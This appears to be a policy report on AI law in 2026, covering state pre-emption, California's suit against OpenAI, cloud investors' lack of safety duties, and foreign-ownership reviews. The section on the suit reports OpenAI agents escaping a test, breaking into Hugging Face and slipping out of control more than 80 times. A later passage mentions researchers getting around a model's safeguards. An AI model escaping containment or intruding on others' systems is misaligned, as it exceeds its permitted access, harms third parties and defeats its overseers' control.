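Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers build a model once for the whole country, so fifty sets of rules would slow them down in a race with China. They add that the largest states would in effect set the rules for the others, whose voters had no say in them. Opponents answer that Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws, so overriding them would leave most of these risks with no binding rules. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the ten-year ban.

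For frontier safety, the complaint about fifty sets of rules is weak so far, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets both states' reporting deadlines. The complaint would be stronger if other states set different thresholds or required approval before release. The point about voters is harder to answer, because the framework a company writes to comply with California law also governs the model that people use in Ohio.

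The latest attempt, a comprehensive AI bill, had not passed Congress by mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Both state laws therefore stand, and the voluntary commitments that companies signed at the White House in September displace neither.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test.

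The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public authorities end a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community at large.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. The break-in may not be a critical safety incident, because the definition mostly requires death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. The law also offers only penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas Bonta is asking the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the ones the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 could still support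 the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. The state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, which would breach SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

The two older laws apply whether or not a model has been sold or released, which is how a test came under them. One of the models was a pre-release version, as City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported, so a rule that applies only after release would not have covered it. The state's case concerns OpenAI's business conduct, alleging that the company removed safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored its tests. OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, as the Florida Attorney General's Office noted when it sued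 the company earlier in the year. California can therefore argue that OpenAI made the decisions and promises at issue inside the state, even if the test servers and the victim were elsewhere.

Unlike the European Commission, which is asking OpenAI about similar incidents, California does not have to get past a research exemption.

The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. American courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and local hazards. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers, while a California appeal court in 2017 held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes. OpenAI could also argue that the break-in ended after two and a half days, so there is nothing left for a court to stop. The state's answer is that the break-in is part of a pattern, since, according to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to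 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, but it is a weak legal defence.

Other states have weaker links to the test. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken their states' consumer protection and privacy laws. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the model as released, although the break-in happened during a test. The difference matters because Pennsylvania can easily regulate a product its residents buy but has far less power over an experiment in another state. Florida's suit concerns ChatGPT, which Floridians use.

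An order against OpenAI's testing would also have effects abroad. OpenAI could write separate terms for Californian users, but it tests a model before it has users anywhere, so a safer test environment would apply equally to the model it later sells in Paris. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of non-profit organisations seeks such orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, four of which have their head offices in California. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under that law must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over.

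## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as investors and hosts

Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic. All three also rent computers to the lab they invested in and sell its models to their own cloud customers. But the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give them no duties for those models. Each law puts its main duties on the company that developed the model, and owning a large share of that company and supplying its computers does not make an investor the developer.

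### What they own

Microsoft reported a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI in its accounts to March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). The figure is calculated as if every instrument convertible into shares had been converted. By March 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Its annual report to the end of June gave the same percentage, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site.

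Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI by the equity method, which American accounting rules prescribe when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it. An investor with control must add the company's whole accounts to its own. OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's board when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their commercial terms in April 2026. Under the new agreement, described in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, though its products still come out first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), so it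 may end up with large stakes in both labs.

Anthropic's investors have less say. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to go public, describes non-voting Class N shares, held mainly by its "strategic business partners". These shares generally gain votes only if the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated party. An independent trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

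A later version of the filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the share sale and Google 13.7 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). That projection assumed a price of $74 a share, but Anthropic sold at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The higher price hardly changes the percentages, because the roughly $10 billion of new shares Google had agreed to buy comes to 120 million shares instead of 135 million, out of some 18 billion. Google's contract also caps its share, Fortune (2026) reported from court documents.

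The cloud contracts are much larger than the investments. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)). OpenAI has committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about nineteen times what Microsoft promised to invest in OpenAI.

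The cloud companies and the AI developers depend on each other. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Anthropic earned about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Its filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

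### Influence and control

Competition authorities have focused most on how much power these deals give the investors. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, can review a deal as a merger if one company gains enough power over another. British law has three levels of power. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect but not decide a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, when an owner decides policy in practice without having most of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, usually more than half the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

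Suppose the cloud company that hosts Tern bought 27 percent of Brazos. It could block some major decisions, such as a change to Brazos's constitution, and Brazos would be reluctant to displease it. The cloud company would probably have material influence. If it could also choose Brazos's chief executive and decide whether Tern went on sale, it would have control.

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no vote, had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and Altman returned to OpenAI within days. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on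 Microsoft for computing power. The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership on competition grounds.

The Anthropic cases ended earlier. In September 2024 the CMA found that the Amazon deal was too small to fall within its powers, because Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and the two companies together did not supply a quarter of any relevant British market. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has since grown so much that size would probably not be an obstacle today, although the CMA would need a new deal to review.

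In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, required all five companies to provide documents. According to its January 2025 staff report, the investors received other benefits besides shares. Depending on the deal, these included consultation rights, some control or exclusivity rights, a share of revenue, and technical and business information that other companies could not get. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff worried that this would make it costly for a lab to change clouds and would leave its rivals short of chips and engineers. They did not find that any company had broken the law.

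### Why the findings moved no safety duty

A merger authority examines whether two companies still compete as independent businesses. If it finds that they don't, it can investigate, impose conditions or block the deal. The AI Act and the state laws instead apply according to who developed the model and, in the EU, who placed it on the market. A finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI would have let the CMA review the partnership, but OpenAI would still have been the provider of its models.

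Even if the cloud company bought all of Brazos, Brazos would still be the provider and keep the provider's duties as long as it sold Tern under its own name. The parent would not have to assess Tern's risks itself. It would, however, decide how well Brazos complied, and California and New York would add its revenue to Brazos's when deciding whether Brazos is a large developer.

Who controls a company can matter more for which government has power over it, but here it changes little because the investors and the labs are all American. The US government could already give orders to Anthropic before Amazon invested in it.

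### Selling another company's model

Anthropic's Claude models are sold through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic remains the provider in all three cases, as Brazos does with its host in Dublin.

The AI Act defines a distributor as a company, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI *system* available in the EU. The definition leaves out models, so a cloud company that sells plain API access to Claude is not legally a distributor and does not have even a distributor's light duties.

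The law treats Microsoft and Amazon alike as hosts of Claude, although they divide the work with Anthropic differently. In Microsoft's Foundry, the part of Azure that sells models, Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles identity checks, billing and the connection to customers, according to answers on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site. Microsoft also tells Anthropic who the customers are and how much they use. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the models itself, so it can see more of what happens on its service than Microsoft can.

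The contracts between them have to carry information in both directions. Article 53 requires the provider to inform companies that want to build the model into their own systems, and an annex to the Act lists the minimum:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits and the rules on acceptable use;
- its release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence;
- the technical means needed to integrate it, and the type and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
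- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

If customers deal only with Azure, the model's provider needs Azure to pass on the information that Article 53 entitles them to. That information does not include the provider's assessment of systemic risk or its tests for dangerous abilities, which go to the AI Office. A bank in Frankfurt that builds a product on Claude therefore has no right under Article 53 to see them and has to rely on what Anthropic publishes.

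Information about accidents has to pass from the host to the developer, and the Act leaves a gap here. Suppose the host in Dublin discovers on 1 October that somebody has copied Tern's weights from its servers, and its contract gives it ten days to tell Brazos. Under the Code of Practice, Brazos then has five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it. The AI Office could hear of the theft on 16 October without anybody having broken the AI Act or missed the Code's reporting deadline. EU cybersecurity law may separately oblige the host to alert a national authority, but that would not notify the Office. Article 55 also makes Brazos responsible for protecting the machines Tern runs on. Brazos doesn't own them, so it has to obtain that protection through the contract too. A sensible contract would give the host a day to report a theft.

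### Selling it under the host's own name

A host can put its own brand on a model in several ways, with different results under the Act.

If one of these companies builds a product around the model, as Microsoft did with its assistant Copilot, it has the same duties as the phone maker in Berlin, which cover the product but not the model.

A host that pays a lab to train a model for it and sells the model under its own name is the model's provider, because it had the model developed. It would have to give the AI Office the risk assessment even if none of its engineers had worked on the training.

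Relabelling is harder to classify. Suppose the host renames Tern "Harbour" and sells API access in Paris without mentioning Brazos. The Act expressly makes a company the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on somebody else's, but it has no such rule for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, Brazos would stay the provider because it supplied the model to a company on the EU market. The customers in Paris would not know whose model they were using, so it is more important that the contract requires the host to pass on the documentation.

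### Claude inside Copilot

Copilot works inside Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs. Microsoft built it on models from OpenAI, which it partly owns, and later added Claude, a competing lab's model. A company's administrator controls whether staff can use Claude in Copilot. If the administrator doesn't change the setting, Microsoft's default applies, and that default has differed by region in 2026.

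Since January, Microsoft has treated Anthropic as a subprocessor, a term from data protection law. The employer decides what happens to its data, Microsoft handles the data for the employer, and Anthropic handles it for Microsoft, under Microsoft's terms. Under the AI Act, Anthropic has the heavier role of model provider, even though this arrangement makes it look like a subcontractor.

| Setting | EU and EFTA | UK | Most other countries |
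|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Copilot, from January 2026 | Off | Off | On |
| Separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint, from May 2026 | On for newer customers | On for newer customers | Main setting already on |
| Claude in Copilot, from 9 December 2026 | On, with processing inside the EU Data Boundary | On, with processing in the US | On |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Off | Off | Off |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's promise to store and process customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). When Microsoft made Claude a default for most of the world in January, Anthropic was processing the data outside the boundary, and Microsoft gave this as the reason for the exception.

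On 5 November Microsoft announced that Claude would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year, but still described the setting as off by default in the EU and EFTA (Lamanna, 2026, *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*). Nine days later Topedia Blog reported that Microsoft would turn it on there on 9 December unless an administrator had already refused (*Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). Britain gets the same default that day, but Anthropic will process British users' data in the United States, Constantin reported (*Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*, 2026).

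If an insurer in Lyon and another in Leeds have never opened this setting, their staff cannot choose Claude in Copilot's chat on 8 December, but they can once the change takes effect. Questions typed in Lyon will then stay in Europe, while those typed in Leeds will cross the Atlantic.

### Data rules or safety rules

Safety rules did not cause this difference. The AI Act does not apply in Britain or Switzerland, and both had the same default as Germany. Leaving Claude off by default would not have freed Anthropic from its duties as a provider under the Act, because any administrator in the EU could turn Claude on from January and Anthropic was selling Claude to Europeans directly. The European default is changing because the processing is moving, and neither company has linked the change to a new safety test.

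Data protection law explains the difference only indirectly. EU law allows companies to send personal data to the United States under certain conditions, and Lamanna describes the boundary as Microsoft's "own" commitment, which goes beyond what regulation requires. Microsoft made the promise because European customers, especially public bodies and regulated businesses, worry about such transfers, and its contracts then required it to keep that promise.

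Microsoft's exceptions support this reading. The company turned Claude on by default in Excel and PowerPoint for newer European customers, although the processing took place outside the boundary, but kept Claude's editing tools in Word off by default. It had decided that letting administrators opt out was enough in Excel and PowerPoint, a choice that a legal ban would not have allowed. In Britain, which was never inside the boundary, the default changes even though the data will still go to America. Business judgement seems to have played a large part there, and Microsoft has not explained in detail why the old default was right for British customers in January but wrong in December.

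A safety measure does affect one row of the table. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that, to detect misuse, Anthropic keeps what users send to Fable 5 and the model's answers for 30 days on every platform, and for up to two years if its filters flag a breach of its rules. Anthropic, not Microsoft, controls the stored data, which may leave the customer's region, so Microsoft keeps these models off until an administrator accepts those terms. The developer's safety practice conflicted with the host's data promises, and the resulting default is the same in Lyon, Leeds and Ohio.

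### Power over a release without the duties

The strongest objection to the present rules is that a company that both invests in a lab and hosts its models can influence when and how they are released without having any safety duties. FTC staff found that these deals give the investors consultation and control rights. OpenAI still has to launch on Microsoft's Azure first in most cases. Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder among the cloud companies, reportedly helped prompt the June order that took Fable 5 offline.

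In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first disputed this and later confirmed it. If the same thing happened in Germany today, OpenAI would be the provider, because it had supplied the model to a company on the EU market. OpenAI would have to explain to the AI Office why it had not sent in its safety report, even though Microsoft had chosen the date.

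The usual reply is that duties should fall on the party that can test the model. A developer has the weights, knows what went into the training, can run the model without its filters and can retrain it if it fails a test. The Gulf fund that owns 9 percent of Brazos can do none of this, and a duty to assess Tern would only lead it to hire consultants to reread Brazos's documents. The phone maker that became Tern's provider because Brazos had excluded the EU had the same problem. Giving several companies the same duty also lets each assume that another has done the work.

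This reply is right about ordinary investors but does not fully cover the cloud companies. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and runs them on its own machines, so it can test them about as well as anyone outside OpenAI. It has much less access to Claude in Foundry, where Anthropic runs the model. Under the principle, Microsoft would have some duties for OpenAI's models and almost none for Claude, regardless of its stake in either company. Hosts can also find important problems, as Amazon's researchers did when they found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. No European or state AI law requires a host to report such problems to anyone other than its contract partner, and the contract may not require even that.

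Testing a model and choosing its release date are also separate powers, and the Indian trial went wrong over the release date. A narrow rule would deal with that better than shared responsibility for the whole assessment. Before making a model available to the public, a company would need the developer's confirmation that the developer had finished its safety work. Until a legislature writes such a rule, a lab has to get it into the contract, which is hard when the other company owns a quarter of the lab and supplies most of its computers. OpenAI has been in a better position to ask since April 2026, when it became free to take its products to other clouds.

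## Foreign ownership: Microsoft's stake in G42 and Meta's purchase of Manus

The cloud companies and the labs they invested in are all American, but when a deal crosses a border, a second government may attach conditions to it or stop it. In 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and G42 accepted American security terms as part of the deal. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus, a Singapore company that Chinese founders had started in China, and the Chinese government made Meta give it up.

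### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 runs data centres and develops models, including Jais, an Arabic language model. The national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) oversees the company, according to AP's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*. American officials feared that China could obtain US technology through G42. In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to non-Chinese technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. AP reported that these firms included G42's Chinese hardware suppliers.

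In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform to Azure. That made the promise about Chinese equipment easier to keep, because Microsoft chooses the hardware in its own cloud.

The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between two private companies, which drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft also took suggestions from members of both parties in Congress. Microsoft says the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI", and checks on who their customers are. The companies have publicly described the subjects the agreement covers but have not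 published its clauses.

G42 is bound by American standards because it promised Microsoft it would follow them. If it breaks the promise, Microsoft can sue or withdraw its services. The US government cannot sue on a contract it didn't sign, but it decides whether G42 gets chips.

### How a chip carries American rules abroad

Suppose a data centre company in Abu Dhabi orders Nvidia chips that a factory in Taiwan will make. American rules follow the chips in several steps:

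1. US export rules cover the chips even if they never pass through the United States, because American technology goes into designing and making them.
2. The seller applies for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can attach conditions, for example on the security of the building or on who may use the chips.
3. The seller puts those conditions into its contract with the data centre company.
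4. The rules still apply after delivery. The company may need American permission to resell the chips to Oman, or even to another company in Abu Dhabi.
5. If the company breaks the rules, BIS can fine it, refuse it more chips or put it on the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence for American goods.

Fines are hard to collect abroad, but a data centre needs new chips every few years, so the threat to withhold them is serious.

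Most licence conditions are private, but one appears in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China. The rule requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, so a Chinese company that wants the chips has to apply American standards to its own customers.

Microsoft's US licences to export chips to the UAE also had conditions. The Biden administration let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, and Microsoft says it got those licences largely because it had met strict cybersecurity and national security requirements. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s under updated safeguards. Microsoft uses the chips to sell models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so the American conditions on the chips apply when those models run in its Emirati data centres.

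### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025 the US planned to replace this case-by-case licensing with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration and required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. According to the law firm King & Spalding, companies could get general permission to build data centres abroad if they accepted strict security standards and quotas.

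The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Brazos would have needed a licence to give G42 a copy of Tern's weights, because Tern was trained with three times that many operations.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. That week in Abu Dhabi, President Trump announced an AI partnership with the UAE. Separate deals replaced a published standard for every country. Their terms were mostly private and depended on what each government could offer.

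The licence requirement for model weights remained legally in effect for eighteen months after Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the replacement two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the original rule was still legally in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it.

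The restrictions on China did not depend on the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that since November 2023 a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. But a Chinese company could still rent chips owned by someone else.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It formally ended the Diffusion Rule and created a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also removed the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Brazos would no longer need a licence under that control to send Tern's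 weights to Abu Dhabi, but BIS could still stop the transfer with a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 2,400 A100s, at 4,992 units each, or roughly 3 percent of what Microsoft's licences let it install in the UAE. A data centre that already serves Chinese customers above this level has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the Abu Dhabi company buys chips to serve a local bank and later rents them to a Shanghai company's subsidiary, it may need a licence for the new use, even though the chips never move.

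### What G42 has agreed to

The UAE partnership includes a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Part of it is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

In July BIS allowed approved buyers in the UAE to get AI chips without a licence. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), approves the UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle but not Anthropic. Anyone else can apply, and the commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The commerce secretary considers US national security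 and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of following export rules.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. BIS did not explain what becoming a U.S. company involves, but it would almost certainly require at least an American parent company. The U.S. government could then give G42 direct orders.

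| Condition on G42 | Source | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Meet US standards on security, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks | Contract with Microsoft, 2024 | Microsoft |
| Cut ties with Chinese technology firms | G42's announcement, 2023 | Nobody directly, but BIS can refuse chips |
| Show US officials who uses the chips | Voluntary pilot | Nobody directly, but BIS can refuse chips |
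| Become American or reapply | US rule, July 2026 | BIS, by letting the approval lapse |
| Get a licence before providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | US rule, November 2026 | BIS |

In the voluntary pilot, called the Common Operating Picture, G42 uses cryptography to track the work on its chips so that American officials can check who is using them. The UAE Embassy, which is promoting the system, promises real-time verification but offers no results.

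Buyers that don't need a licence still have to follow the November rule on Chinese customers. BIS put that rule in the part of the export rules that restricts particular uses and users, and it wrote in July that its approvals do not override that part.

### The American fund that invested in Manus

Butterfly Effect started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Manus relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

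That spring Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. The news site Semafor then reported that the US Treasury had asked Benchmark about it. The Treasury enforces the outbound investment rules, which since January 2025 have restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain technologies. For AI, the rules depend mostly on the computation used to train a model:

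| Chinese company's model | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | Not invest |
| Above 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| Above 10^23 operations | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
| Smaller | Nothing, unless the system is for certain uses, such as military ones |

The EU also uses 10^25 operations as the threshold for identifying models with systemic risk, and it imposes safety duties on their developers. Under the American rules, crossing the threshold only cuts the developer off from American investors, who have no duty to ask how the model behaves.

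Benchmark's lawyers reportedly reasoned that the rules did not apply because Manus built on other companies' models and did not develop its own. That argument works well for an agent that only sends requests to Claude. It is weaker if the company has substantively modified an open-weight model, because the rules treat that as development. The Treasury has announced no penalty, and no court has examined the argument.

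Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that re-incorporating in Singapore let the parent company get around the American restrictions. The move could not have helped Benchmark, which had already invested. It might not have helped later investors either, because the rules also cover a company outside China if Chinese citizens and companies together own at least half of it.

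Meta's purchase raised fewer difficulties in Washington. The outbound rules exempt an American buyer that acquires all the Chinese owners' shares, provided the company is then no longer Chinese. From the American point of view, such a deal removes technology from Chinese control, which is also why the Chinese government objected to Meta's purchase.

### China undoes the sale

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times Manus's earlier valuation of $500 million. Meta began building Manus's technology into its own chatbots, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

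In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus broke Chinese rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export controls. Meta replied in March that it had met every legal requirement. That month the Chinese authorities called two Manus founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, as Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters.

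On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered everyone involved to withdraw from the deal. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The office that reviews foreign investment for national security made the decision under measures in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

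The measures let the office prohibit a foreign investor from gaining control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, including important information technology. If the deal has already closed, the office can order the buyer to undo it. Its decisions are final, so Meta could not appeal.

The measures apply to direct and indirect investment in China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, apparently so that it could look past the company's legal structure to the business that had developed in China. In O'Melveny's view, a company that moves abroad is still subject to Chinese review if its core technology, founders or research came from China or still have links there.

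China could enforce the ban partly because two of Manus's founders were in Beijing and could not leave. Meta also risked losing business from advertisers in China, who brought in about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. The NDRC gave no reasons for choosing investment review over the Commerce Ministry's options, but it probably did so because a review could ban the whole deal without identifying a particular controlled technology.

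Meta complied. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told certain users that it would delete the data they had created since Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. The order on ownership therefore also affected Manus's customers.

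TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed that Manus was independent again under its original founders by early September. Its ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported discussions that could make Tencent, the Chinese internet company, Manus's largest shareholder.

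### What the move to Singapore changed

When Manus moved its legal home to Singapore, it came under a new government but remained subject to China's. China treated Manus as Chinese because the business started there. The American outbound investment rules would have treated it as Chinese if Chinese citizens owned half of it. Under the American chip rules, Manus counts as Singaporean as long as its headquarters and its ultimate parent are outside China.

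The failed sale also changed Manus's access to chips. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, because it considers them likely routes for smuggling to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the sale, so Manus could have used the exemption under Meta. As an independent company in Singapore, it needs a licence for any such chips it buys. If Tencent or another Chinese company became its ultimate parent, it would need one wherever it set up its servers.

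Founders who build a company in China and move it abroad now have to expect that Beijing can veto a sale to an American buyer. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect among such founders. How far the veto extends is uncertain, because the NDRC gave no reasons and acted a few weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, when both governments may have wanted bargaining chips. The deal also drew unusual attention because of its price and the start-up's fame. A company that Chinese engineers started in Singapore, with no office in Beijing, would have a much better case against a veto than Manus had.

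### Gulf money in American labs

Foreigners also invest in American labs, and those investments face a different review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can examine any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. It can also examine smaller stakes in companies that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, nonpublic technical information or a say in decisions about the technology.

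Whether CFIUS can review the Gulf fund's 9 percent stake in Brazos depends on the terms. If the fund only holds shares and collects dividends, CFIUS probably has no power over the stake. If the fund also gets a board observer seat and a briefing on how Brazos trained Tern, CFIUS can review the deal. It could allow the investment on condition that the fund gives up the seat and Brazos withholds its technical work from the fund, or the president could block the investment.

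CFIUS conditions must address a national security risk that the deal creates. If Tern was already good at helping people build weapons before the fund invested, CFIUS could not use the investment to make Brazos fix that.

In 2024, a CFIUS review of G42's planned stake in Cerebras, an American chipmaker, delayed Cerebras's initial public offering. The companies changed G42's shares to non-voting ones, and CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025.

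MGX, an investment firm backed by the UAE, is the best-known Gulf investor in the labs themselves and has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the public doesn't know whether it reviewed these stakes or attached conditions to them. Even without CFIUS conditions, Anthropic's share structure limits what an investor could ask for, because its trust and founders hold most of the voting power.

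MGX's money seems to have bought more goodwill in Washington than influence over models. In the July rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" chip licences involving MGX. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), released the same day, linked the easing to the UAE's promise to match its data centre investments at home with investments in the US. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testify about the rule's security risks. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) pointed out that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment.

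### Security, access and model safety

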